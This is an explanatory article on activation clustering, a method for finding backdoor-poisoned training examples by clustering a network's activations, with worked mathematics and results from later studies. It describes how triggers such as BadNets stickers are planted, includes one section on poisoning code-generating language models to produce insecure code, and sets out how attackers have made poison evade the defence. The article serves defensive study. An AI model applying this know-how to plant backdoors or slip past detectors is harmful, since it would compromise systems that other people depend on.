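# Activation clustering for separating poisoned from clean training examples

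## Backdoor poisoning and what the defender can see

Activation clustering is a method for finding training examples that an attacker has planted in a dataset to give a neural network a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, most of them at IBM, introduced the method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, a preprint of November 2018. The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset, records the network's internal activations for each training example, and uses them to try to separate planted examples from clean ones.

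### A stop sign with a sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the usual example, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists it as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues worked with a network that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. They copied images of stop signs from the training set, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, and changed its label to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the original and altered images together.

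The altered images are the poisoned examples, and the yellow square is the trigger. Stop signs are the source class, which is the true class of the poisoned images. Speed limits are the target class, which the backdoored network assigns to inputs with the trigger. The trained network classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95 percent confidence.

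The network can learn this backdoor through normal training. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, and the yellow square distinguishes the stop signs labelled "speed limit" from those labelled "stop".

This is a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned examples carry the wrong label. Anyone who looked at one would see a stop sign labeled as a speed-limit sign. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples are correctly labeled, as when the trigger is added to real speed-limit signs. This makes them harder to spot by eye, and in some tests it has also hidden them from activation clustering.

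*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) argues that blatant mislabelling would make a human inspector suspicious, but a defender who looks through the data may have very few poisoned examples to find. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The resulting network classified about 90 percent of test images containing the trigger as the target class.

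Those 250 images are 0.5 percent of the dataset and nearly 5 percent of the target class (250 out of 5,250), and the literature uses similar names for both figures. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the "poisoning rate" as a share of the whole training set. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) defines the "poisoning ratio" as a share of the target class. Calling the first the "dataset poisoning rate" and the second the "within-class poison share" avoids confusion. The within-class share matters more for activation clustering because the method processes the data one class at a time.

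### Why ordinary testing misses the backdoor

A developer normally judges a network by its accuracy on test images held back from training. If those images are ordinary, none carries the trigger, so the score measures only the behaviour the attacker wanted to leave intact. The poisoned sign classifier of Gu and colleagues scored 89.3 percent on clean signs, against 90.0 percent for the same network trained without poison. The drop was larger for speed limit signs, from 88.3 to 82.9 percent. But a developer would need the unpoisoned network to notice that drop, and cannot train one with only the poisoned data.

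The drop in clean accuracy can also be no larger than the ordinary variation between training runs. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 five times without poison and five times with a dataset poisoning rate of 10 percent. Mean accuracy on clean test images was 77.9 percent without poison and 76.2 percent with it, and the standard deviation between the poisoned runs was 1.8 points. The poisoned models assigned 97.2 percent of triggered test images to the target class. NIST notes that poisoning intended to reduce a model's overall performance, by contrast, usually does show up in standard performance figures.

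### Hidden layers and activations

If the answers on ordinary inputs give nothing away, the defender can still look at how the network arrives at them.

An image classifier of this kind is a chain of layers. The first takes in the pixel values as a list of numbers, and each later layer takes in the list that the layer before it put out. A layer consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Gu and colleagues write this as

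$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the list of outputs of layer $i$, $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the constants, and $\phi$ is the simple function. Training sets the weights and constants. The outputs $a_i$ are the layer's activations, and the hidden layers are those that lie between the input and the final answer.

The handwritten-digit classifier from the same paper, for example, takes in each 28-by-28-pixel image as 784 numbers. Its last hidden layer has 512 neurons, so each image produces a vector of 512 activations, or a point in 512-dimensional space. The output layer uses only those 512 numbers to compute ten probabilities, one for each digit.

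A network can assign two images to the same class even when their last-layer activations are quite different. Activation clustering depends on this. A backdoored network classifies both a stop sign with a sticker and a genuine speed-limit sign as speed-limit signs, but their activations should lie apart.

### The threat model

In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can manipulate some fraction of the training examples, including their labels, but cannot interfere with the training process or the finished model. The attacker could be a dishonest data curator, a malicious crowd worker, or anyone who has compromised a source of training data. This is plausible because much training data comes from crowdsourcing platforms, customer reviews and social media posts.

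Chen and colleagues also define the attacker's goal. The network must assign an input from the source class to the target class when the input carries the trigger, and it must give any input without the trigger the same answer that a clean network would. The second condition is an ideal that a working backdoor can miss by a few points, as the drop in accuracy on speed limits in the BadNets experiment shows.

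Gu and colleagues gave their attacker much more power. In their main scenario, the attacker is an outside firm that a customer pays to train a network. The firm can change the data and the training settings, or even set the weights by hand. The customer receives only the finished network, so they can't use activation clustering to search the training data for poisoned images. The method also can't help someone who downloads a ready-made network without its training data.

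In the threat model of Chen and colleagues, the defender has the whole suspect dataset, including any poison, and the network trained on it, and so can compute the activations of every training example. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate, as Tamang states explicitly for a later test of the method. The defender also has no examples known to be clean against which to check suspect images, and so can only compare the suspect examples with one another.

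### Where the method came from

Activation clustering's main selling point in 2018 was that it needed no trusted data. Chen and colleagues reviewed earlier defences and found that most relied on such data. One group of defences from 2017 needed between 10,000 and 60,000 verified images to protect a classifier for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, which has 60,000 training images. Another, from 2018, needed a trusted test set and reduced the network's accuracy. General methods for detecting outliers in training data were much weaker without clean data to calibrate them. Other defences judged training examples by their effect on the model's performance, which fails against backdoors because the defender has no triggered inputs on which to measure the harm.

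Chen and colleagues described activation clustering as the first method to detect backdoor poison without verified and trusted data, but Tran and colleagues posted a rival method in the same month that needs no trusted data either. The rival method does require an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, and it removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a bound of 250 and ten classes, the defender discards 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Two of the tests that Chen and colleagues proposed for telling poison from clean data also assume a limit on how much of a class the attacker can poison.

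The paper had eight authors, seven at IBM Research and one at the University of Michigan. They presented it in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 at the SafeAI workshop, part of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. It won the workshop's best paper award, according to *SafeAI 2019*, a summary of the workshop by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They released the code in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose documentation lists it as "Activation Defence".

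Researchers have continued to compare new defences with activation clustering. Guo and colleagues did so in 2023, and their defence again requires a small set of clean examples for every class. NIST lists activation clustering among the ways to clean a training set, but cautions that such methods work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data than against stealthy attacks.

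The defender trains the network on the suspect data, feeds every training example through it, and records the last-layer activations. For each class separately, the defender reduces each activation vector to about ten numbers and splits the vectors into two clusters with the standard k-means algorithm. K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender needs a further test to decide if one of them is suspect. Chen and colleagues offer three tests, based on the relative size of the clusters, how cleanly they separate, and how a network retrained without one of them classifies the examples left out. The defender then removes or relabels the poison and trains again.

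### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues count only test images from the other classes, because a network can classify a speed-limit sign with a sticker as a speed limit without having a backdoor. The formula that Abbasi and colleagues give includes the target class, which slightly inflates the rate. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect network without a backdoor would score 10 percent. Tamang, who excludes the target class, measured 3.9 percent on CIFAR-10 networks trained without poison. A test of a detector is not very informative if the network did not learn the backdoor, so Guo and colleagues use only attacks with a success rate above 90 percent and a loss of clean accuracy below one percentage point.

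Evaluating a detector requires two figures. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and a detector flags 475 of them along with 1,485 of the 49,500 clean ones. Its true positive rate is 95 percent and its false positive rate is 3 percent. Even with these good rates, about three out of four flagged images are clean.

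This detector would look very different on other metrics that some papers report. Its accuracy, the share of all images it sorts correctly, is 97 percent, mainly because nearly all the images are clean and it doesn't flag most of those. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, is only 24 percent. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, is 0.39. In a class without poisoned images, the true positive rate is undefined, so the false positive rate is the figure to check.

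Both rates depend on where the defender sets the threshold for suspicion. A looser threshold catches more poison but also flags more clean examples. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate and measure the area under the curve (AUC). Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Guo and colleagues compute an AUC for activation clustering by varying the threshold on relative cluster size. They can draw the curve because they planted the poison and know which examples are poisoned. A defender has to pick one threshold without knowing this, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee that the chosen threshold will work.

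## Why poisoned examples should activate the network differently

Chen and colleagues give an argument for why the poisoned examples of a dirty-label attack should produce different activations from clean examples with the same label. The BadNets stop sign illustrates its four steps:

1. A poisoned example keeps the features of its source class. A stop sign with a yellow square on it is still a red octagon.
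2. The network must still tell the source class from the target class on clean inputs. The training set contains plenty of ordinary stop signs with the correct label.
3. The features of a stop sign therefore can't lead the network to the answer "speed limit" by themselves. The network has to get there by using the trigger.
4. The last-layer activations reflect this different route to the same answer.

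A toy network with three neurons in its last hidden layer shows how this could work. Suppose the first neuron responds to the shape of a stop sign, the second to the digits on a speed-limit sign, and the third to the yellow square. An ordinary stop sign produces the activations (1, 0, 0), an ordinary speed-limit sign (0, 1, 0), and a poisoned stop sign (1, 0, 1). The output layer computes two scores from these activations and picks the higher one:

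$$\text{stop} = 2a_1, \qquad \text{speed limit} = 2a_2 + 3a_3$$

The ordinary stop sign scores 2 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit". The poisoned one scores 2 and 3, so the network labels it a speed limit, just like the real speed-limit sign, which scores 0 and 2. But the poisoned sign is closer to the ordinary stop sign, at a distance of 1, than to the real speed-limit sign, at a distance of √3, or about 1.7.

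The claim about the last hidden layer is the weakest part of the argument. Training pushes the network towards the right labels but does not directly constrain its hidden activations, so an earlier layer could respond to the yellow square by switching the first neuron off and the second one on. The poisoned sign would then produce (0, 1, 0), the same as a clean speed-limit sign, and clustering the last hidden layer's activations could not separate the two. Only experiments can show whether real networks do this.

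### Natural variation within a class

Clean examples of a class also differ from one another. Speed-limit signs, for instance, show different numbers, and two-means could split the class by number instead of by whether the examples are poisoned. Chen and colleagues expect this variation to matter less, because training requires the network to separate the source class from the target class but not to separate examples that share a label.

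Researchers have observed an extreme form of this effect, called neural collapse, in which the activations of all examples in a class converge on the class average. *FG-UAP* (2022) writes it as

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\left\{(h_{i,c} - \mu_c)(h_{i,c} - \mu_c)^\top\right\} \to 0$$

where $h_{i,c}$ is the last-layer activation vector of example $i$ in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ is the average vector of that class. The matrix $\Sigma_W$ measures how widely examples scatter around their class averages.

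Neural collapse would make natural variation negligible, but it could also erase the difference the defender is looking for. The poisoned stop sign is labeled "speed limit", so complete collapse would move it to the same point as the clean speed-limit signs. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) presents evidence that backdoor triggers weaken the collapse. On every measure, clean networks collapsed at least as much as backdoored ones. This is consistent with poisoned examples staying apart from clean ones, but weaker collapse could also mean that the classes are just more scattered.

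To test the effect of natural variation within a class, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Two-means separated poison from clean data with 99.9 percent accuracy, rather than splitting the clean digits from one another or the poison by its source. It also made no errors on a class of warning signs, from pedestrian crossings to traffic lights, with poison made from both stop signs and speed limit signs.

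They also plotted the activations from the merged-digit experiment in three dimensions. The poisoned examples lay together, close to the clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less well separated from one another, which fits the argument, since the network never had to tell those digits apart.

### Clustering pixels instead of activations

Chen and colleagues tested whether poisoned images could be separated without using the network's activations by running the same procedure on the raw pixels of MNIST images. When 10 percent of the images in a class were poisoned, clustering the raw pixels gave an accuracy of 58.6 percent and an F1 score of 15.8 percent. Clustering the activations gave nearly 100 percent on both.

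Pixel clustering did even worse than its accuracy suggests. Nine out of ten images were clean, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 90 percent accurate. The accuracy and F1 score together imply that pixel clustering flagged about 39 percent of the poisoned images and about 39 percent of the clean ones, which is no better than guessing. The F1 score was 48.6 percent for images labelled 0 but less than 0.1 percent for images labelled 1 or 7.

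When poison made up 33 percent of a class, however, pixel clustering reached an accuracy of 90.8 percent and an F1 score of 86.4 percent. It caught nearly nine tenths of the poison and flagged about 8 percent of the clean images. The pixels therefore contain some of the difference, which is unsurprising because every poisoned image shows a different digit from its label. The network makes the difference much easier to find when poison is scarcer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the separation in the activations comes from the trigger and how much from the wrong digit.

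### Does the poison stay near its source class?

Later work casts doubt on the idea that poison keeps the activations of its source class. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned a dataset of traffic-sign images with 43 classes. When all the poison came from one source class and made up 0.5 percent of the dataset, the network still assigned 54.6 percent of triggered images from all classes to the target class. With poison from ten source classes, making up 4.9 percent of the dataset, the figure was 95.8 percent.

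They also pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the classes. The network assigned at least 98.7 percent of these to the target class, so the trigger was enough even without the source class. In a plot of the activations, poison from two different source classes partly overlapped, while clean images of the target class were separate from both.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) measured the distances between average activations on CIFAR-10, in the layer just before the output. The averages of the nine non-target classes lay between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the average of the target class. When the researchers added the trigger to images from those nine classes, the distances fell to between 1.1 and 1.8 units. Each triggered group was therefore at least 3.6 units from its own source class, and so much closer to the target class. Even images from the target class moved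 1.9 units when they received the trigger.

This differs from the 2018 plot, in which the poison sat beside its source class. The CIFAR-10 poison was still some distance from the clean target images and was more tightly packed than clean examples, which should help a clustering algorithm. But that distance was several times smaller than the gap between the source and target classes, so the defender has less separation to exploit than the original argument implies. Two-means can still find such poison. In Tamang's CIFAR-10 networks, it caught 92 percent of the mislabelled images with a patch when 1 percent of the dataset was poisoned, and 96 percent when 5 percent was.

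### Triggers that work on one class or differ between images

If an ordinary trigger is enough to produce the target label by itself, a natural test is a source-specific trigger, which works only on images from one class. The network then has to combine the trigger with the features of that class. Guo and colleagues tested both a source-specific trigger and an ordinary one that works on every class on CIFAR-10, using 3-by-3-pixel patches and five within-class poison shares between 9.6 and 45 percent.

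Activation clustering did about equally well against source-specific and ordinary triggers, and its performance depended more on the amount of poison than on the kind of trigger. With the source-specific trigger, it worked very well when poisoned examples made up at least 18.6 percent of the class, but its AUC fell to about 0.75 at 13.4 percent and below. With the ordinary trigger, the AUC fell to 0.77 as the share decreased.

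With the ordinary trigger, the poisoned examples could still be distinguished by their activations, and the drop came from two-means failing to pick them out. Guo and colleagues' own method also begins by clustering activations, but it uses a different algorithm and some clean examples, and its AUC stayed close to 1.

Tang and colleagues got a much worse result with source-specific triggers on traffic signs. The activations of poisoned and clean images overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, and the quality of the two-means split did not distinguish the target class from clean classes. A shortage of poisoned images can't explain this failure, since they would have made up nearly half of a class of average size. The result is awkward for the argument Chen and colleagues made in 2018. They describe a network that detects both the source class and the trigger, which a source-specific trigger requires,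 yet the separation largely disappeared.

Triggers can also differ from one image to the next, so the poisoned examples share no fixed pixel pattern. Guo and colleagues tested a trigger that slightly warps each image. Activation clustering again did well when poison made up a larger share of its class and poorly when the share was smallest. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested three attacks with per-image triggers on CIFAR-10, with 10 percent of the dataset poisoned. Activation clustering caught between 90.4 and 99.9 percent of the poison and flagged almost no clean images. All the poison had the same target class, so it made up roughly half of that class, a share that suits two-means.

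A shared trigger doesn't guarantee that activation clustering will work, either. In the same tests, it caught 99.5 percent of the poisoned examples from BadNets but none from Blend, another attack that uses one trigger for all images.

Activation clustering did far worse when Hou and colleagues made every class a target by relabelling poisoned images from each class as the next class. The trigger alone can't determine the attacker's label in this case, because that label also depends on what the image shows. Against seven such attacks, activation clustering caught at most 0.04 percent of the poisoned images while flagging about 10 percent of the clean ones.

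Chen and colleagues' MNIST attack also relabelled each digit as the next one, but activation clustering was almost perfect against it, so this arrangement does not always defeat the method. Hou and colleagues spread the poison over ten classes, so it made up only about 10 percent of each class. Two-means also struggled at that level in Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, so the small share of poison in each class may explain part of the failure.

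### The choice of layer

Chen and colleagues found that on MNIST they could detect poisoned examples better using only the last hidden layer than using all the layers, though they report no figures for the comparison. They argue that early layers mostly add noise because they respond to simple features that have little to do with whether an example is poisoned.

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) found that, for some attacks, poisoned and clean examples were not clearly separable in the layer most earlier defences used, the one just before the network's final fully connected layers. The difference tended to peak at a "critical layer", which a defender can locate using examples known to be clean, but activation clustering has no such examples.

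Hou and colleagues plotted the activations of several layers under different attacks. When every class was a target and the trigger was a simple patch, poisoned examples were separate from clean ones in shallow and middle layers, but the separation faded in deeper layers. With a warping trigger, most layers showed no clear separation.

Their own method, FLARE, combines unusual activations from many layers and can leave out the last few. It caught 95.8 to 100 percent of the poisoned examples in the seven CIFAR-10 attacks where activation clustering had caught almost none. The network did respond differently to the poisoned examples, but the last layer alone was not enough to find them. FLARE also uses a different clustering algorithm, so the additional layers may not explain all of the improvement.

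There is less reason to leave out the last layers in activation clustering than in FLARE. FLARE clusters the whole dataset at once, so the strong differences between classes in the last layers make it harder to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Activation clustering avoids this problem by clustering each class separately.

How the defender compresses the activations also affects which layers are useful. Guo and colleagues used UMAP, a method that tries to preserve which points are neighbours, and found that poisoned examples were easy to distinguish in every layer. The last hidden layer is a reasonable default, but finding no clusters there is weak evidence that the data is clean.

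### Poison without a trigger

The argument for separation depends on the trigger, so it gives no reason to expect activation clustering to work without one. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested such a case on models that write Python code from a description of a programming task. The poisoned training examples pair an ordinary description with code that does the job but contains a security flaw. This is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because no added pattern sets it off. The attack aims to make the model write insecure code for certain kinds of request.

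Improta poisoned 5 to 20 percent of the training data for three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, and tested four versions of activation clustering. These combined two ways of compressing the activations with two clustering algorithms, including two-means. The best F1 scores, at the highest poisoning rates, were 0.34 for CodeT5+ and 0.40 for AST-T5. CodeBERT, which was also the weakest at writing code, often scored close to zero.

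These scores are very low. If 20 percent of the examples are poisoned, a detector that flags every example has a precision of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.33. The best result for CodeT5+ was almost identical, and the best for AST-T5 was only slightly better.

On clean data, accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.99, depending on the model and the version of the method. At the low end, the detector flagged 61 percent of a dataset that contained no poison. A program that scans code for known security flaws did better, with an F1 score of 0.70 at a poisoning rate of 20 percent. The poison was therefore partly recognisable from the code itself, even though clustering the activations did not reveal it.

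The study's dataset contains only 1,610 pairs of descriptions and code, and CodeT5+ and AST-T5 have only about 220 million parameters each. Improta cautions that the results may not carry over to larger models or other kinds of poisoning, and that different clustering settings might have changed them. Still, the failure is what would be expected from the 2018 argument, because without a trigger the network has no separate route to the attacker's output.

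### Attackers who work against the separation

Chen and colleagues considered whether an attacker could avoid detection by making poisoned examples produce the same activations as clean ones. They thought this would be hard because it would have to work for whatever network design and training settings the defender chose. They also expected such poison to generalise badly to new inputs, so the attacker would lose the convenience of a simple trigger like a Post-it note. They saw no obvious way around the defence, but called for further work.

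Nine months later, Tang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only part of the training data can produce a working backdoor whose poisoned examples largely overlap with clean ones in the last hidden layer. Hou and colleagues also conclude that more advanced attacks can easily bypass defences that look at a single layer. Separation is common in ordinary dirty-label attacks, but a backdoor can work without it, and a defender can't count on it against an attacker who knows about activation clustering.

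An attacker may still struggle to remove every trace from the network. Hou and colleagues tested FLARE on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean examples. FLARE caught 92.1 percent of the poisoned examples and flagged about 1 percent of the clean ones.

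## Reducing each class's activations and splitting them in two

Even if poisoned examples activate the network differently, the defender has to find the difference without knowing which examples are poisoned or which class the attacker chose. Chen and colleagues do this in six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the last-layer activations of every training example.
3. Group the activation vectors by class.
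4. Reduce each vector to about ten numbers.
5. Split each group with two-means, which is k-means with two clusters.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The defender deliberately trains the network on the poisoned data, because a network that has not learned the backdoor has no separate response to the trigger for the clustering to find.

In step 4, the defender reduces each class's activations separately, so the reduced values describe how examples differ within that class. In Tamang's CIFAR-10 experiments, each class had about 5,000 vectors of 8,192 activations, and the reduction shortened each vector to ten numbers.

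### Grouping by label or by predicted class

In step 3, Chen and colleagues group the examples by label in their text, but by the trained network's predicted class in their pseudocode. The groupings differ when the network's prediction for a training example doesn't match its label, which often happens with real networks.

Suppose the speed-limit class contains 5,000 clean signs and 500 poisoned stop signs, and the network has learned to classify only 450 of the poisoned ones as speed limits. Grouping by label keeps all 500 together, while grouping by prediction puts 450 in the speed-limit group and the other 50 in the stop-sign group. There, the 50 make up about 1 percent of the examples and look like the clean stop signs. Two-means would almost certainly miss them, leaving them in the training set with the wrong label.

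One advantage of grouping by prediction is that an honest labelling mistake, such as a warning sign labelled "speed limit", may end up among the other warning signs instead of far from everything else in the speed-limit group.

Public code follows the text in grouping by label. This includes the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module, which takes the training labels as an input, and Tamang's code.

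### Why distances blur in high dimensions

Chen and colleagues reduce the vectors because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the activations in a class have $d$ independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two random examples then averages $2d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$. With 10 coordinates, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is about 9, so some pairs are much closer than others. With 512 coordinates, the average is 1,024 and the standard deviation is only 64, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart.

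Moving the poisoned examples 4 units away from the clean ones adds 16 to the average squared distance between a clean and a poisoned example. With 10 coordinates, the average rises from 20 to 36, an increase of nearly two standard deviations. With 512 coordinates, it rises from 1,024 to 1,040, a quarter of a standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

This arithmetic overstates the problem for two-means. The activations of a real network are correlated, so a few directions can hold much of the variation. Two-means also compares each example with a cluster's average, where much of the noise cancels out, instead of with other single examples. Chen and colleagues got roughly equal results with six, ten and fourteen dimensions, so the number doesn't seem to matter much within that range.

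### What PCA and ICA keep

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the examples vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. The defender keeps each example's position along the first ten directions and discards the rest.

PCA doesn't use labels or triggers, so it keeps the difference between poisoned and clean examples only if that difference adds enough variance. If poisoned examples make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and their average activation is a distance $D$ from the clean average, they add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. With a distance of 4 units, they add 1.44 when the share is 10 percent, but only about 0.16 when it is 1 percent. PCA can therefore discard the difference before clustering if only a small share of the class is poisoned.

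In ordinary attacks, the poison can cause more variation than anything else in the class. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using singular values, which measure how widely the examples spread along each principal direction. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, while the next one rose only from 892 to 1,031. Adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the largest from 1,194 to 1,613. In both cases, PCA would very likely keep the difference between poisoned and clean examples.

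Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions that are statistically independent, meaning an example's position along one gives no information about its position along the others. Chen and colleagues found ICA more effective than PCA but gave no figures for the comparison.

The reason may be that ICA rescales the data, rather than that it finds independent directions. The usual algorithm, FastICA, starts with PCA, rescales the directions it keeps so that they all have the same variance, and then rotates them to make them as independent as possible. Two-means depends only on the distances between points, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the rotation has no effect on the best split, but the rescaling does. After PCA alone, directions with more natural variation count for more in the split, whereas FastICA makes all the directions it keeps count equally.

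### How two-means works

*SCRUB-FL* (2026), which uses activation clustering as one part of a larger defence, gives the k-means objective for a single class. If the two clusters are called $A$ and $B$, the task is to choose them so that they minimise

$$E = \sum_{x \in A} \lVert x - m_A \rVert^2 + \sum_{x \in B} \lVert x - m_B \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the activation vector of one example, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the averages of the two clusters. In words, the best split is the one with the smallest total squared distance between the examples and the average of their own cluster.

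Checking every possible split would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with two guesses for the averages. It assigns each example to the nearer average, recalculates each average from the examples assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments no longer change. Neither step can increase the total.

Suppose the reduction leaves one number per example. Five clean examples have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, two poisoned ones have 10 and 11, and the starting guesses for the two cluster centers are 1 and 4.

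| Round | Cluster A | Cluster B | New averages | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 1.5 and 6.6 | 53.7 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 10, 11 | 2.5 and 8.7 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10, 11 | 3 and 10.5 | 10.5 |

In the next round nothing moves, and the split has separated the poison from the clean examples.

The split can also go wrong when the poison is clearly visible. For example, nine clean examples could lie in a row, 1 unit apart, with one poisoned example 5 units above the middle one. Putting the poisoned example in its own cluster leaves an average squared distance of 6.0 between the examples and their cluster centres. The best split instead cuts the row near its middle and groups the poisoned example with one half, which lowers the average to 3.9.

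If the poisoned example is 8 units above the row, isolating it still leaves 6.0 but cutting the row leaves 7.2, so the best split now isolates the poisoned example.

However, two-means may not find the best split. In both versions of this example, the algorithm stops at either split if it starts close enough to that split, because no single update improves the total. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the result with the smallest total.

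### When two-means isolates the poison

The same comparison gives a rough condition for large classes. Splitting a class in two lowers the average squared distance by an amount that depends only on the clusters' sizes and how far their averages are from the whole class's average.

If one cluster holds all the poison and the other all the clean examples, the clean average lies $\varepsilon D$ from the overall average and the poison average lies $(1-\varepsilon)D$ from it. Weighting the squared distances by the sizes of the clusters gives the reduction:

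$$(1-\varepsilon)(\varepsilon D)^2 + \varepsilon\big((1-\varepsilon)D\big)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$$

The main alternative is to cut the class in half across its widest direction. Let $\lambda$ be the variance along that direction, and suppose the examples follow a bell curve. The average of each half then lies $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations from the middle, so this split lowers the average squared distance by $(2/\pi)\lambda$. Isolating the poison is the better split when

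$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2 > \frac{2}{\pi}\lambda, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{D}{\sqrt{\lambda}} > \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

| Within-class poison share | Distance needed, in standard deviations along the widest direction |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1.7 |
| 15% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 3.7 |
| 1% | 8.0 |

When the poison share is small, dividing the amount of poison by four roughly doubles the distance required to separate it from the clean examples. This fits the results of Guo and colleagues, in which activation clustering became less effective as the poison share fell.

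Tran and colleagues proved a condition for their method, spectral signatures, that depends on the poisoned share in a similar way. They score each example by its position along the direction in which the class varies most. Their proof requires the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages to be at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance in any direction. At a poisoned share of 5 percent, the required distance is about 11 standard deviations. This larger figure doesn't mean their method is worse than two-means, because their guarantee covers distributions of any shape and they did not try to find the smallest constant that works.

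The condition for two-means, by contrast, is only approximate. It assumes that the clean and poisoned examples form clouds of the same shape, that the line joining the clouds' centers is at right angles to the widest direction, and that the algorithm finds the best split. It also assumes that the clean examples follow a bell curve along the widest direction. If a clean class instead consists of two tight, equally large groups, such as two kinds of speed-limit sign, splitting them apart removes all of $\lambda$ rather than 64 percent of it. The poison would then have to be about 25 percent further away, or 4.6 standard deviations if it makes up 5 percent of the class.

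Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that the clusters will fully separate poisoned from clean examples. Two-means draws its boundary halfway between the two clusters' averages. Suppose 5 percent of the class is poisoned, the poisoned and clean averages are 3.7 standard deviations apart, and the clean examples vary as much towards the poison as along their widest direction. About 3 percent of the clean examples would then fall on the wrong side of the boundary. With 19 clean examples for every poisoned one, nearly 40 percent of the "poison" cluster would be clean.

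Rescaling the directions, as FastICA does, changes the condition. Isolating the poison must now remove more than $2/\pi$ of the variance along the line between the two averages, which works out as

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2 > 1.75\,s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the natural variance along that line. This is easier to satisfy than the condition for PCA if the class's widest direction has more than 2.75 times as much variance as the direction towards the poison. If natural variation is about equal in all directions, rescaling makes the poison harder to isolate. ICA's advantage in the 2018 experiments may therefore not hold for every network and dataset.

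### Other clustering algorithms

Chen and colleagues also tried three alternatives to two-means, which isn't an obvious choice for finding rare examples. Gaussian mixture models can fit clusters of different sizes and shapes, DBSCAN groups points in dense regions and can leave isolated points unclustered, and affinity propagation determines the number of clusters from the data. They found k-means the best in speed and accuracy, but again report no numbers.

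Their tests used large amounts of poison, which suit two-means. The defence of Guo and colleagues uses density-based clustering instead, and it kept working at smaller shares of poison. Improta tried another alternative, hierarchical clustering, on poisoned code without success. This method starts with each example in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until two remain.

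### Public implementations

IBM added activation clustering to its toolbox in version 0.3.0, with sample code for an image classifier, according to IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*. Other researchers have since written their own versions. TrojanZoo, a toolkit for testing backdoor attacks and defences, has one in TrojanVision's *training_filtering* module, and BackdoorBench, a benchmark for the same purpose, has one in its *defense.ac* module. All three use k-means with two clusters by default.

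| Implementation | Reduction | Dimensions | What counts as poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' experiments | ICA | 10 | A cluster that a retrained network assigns to another class |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | PCA | 10 | The smaller cluster |
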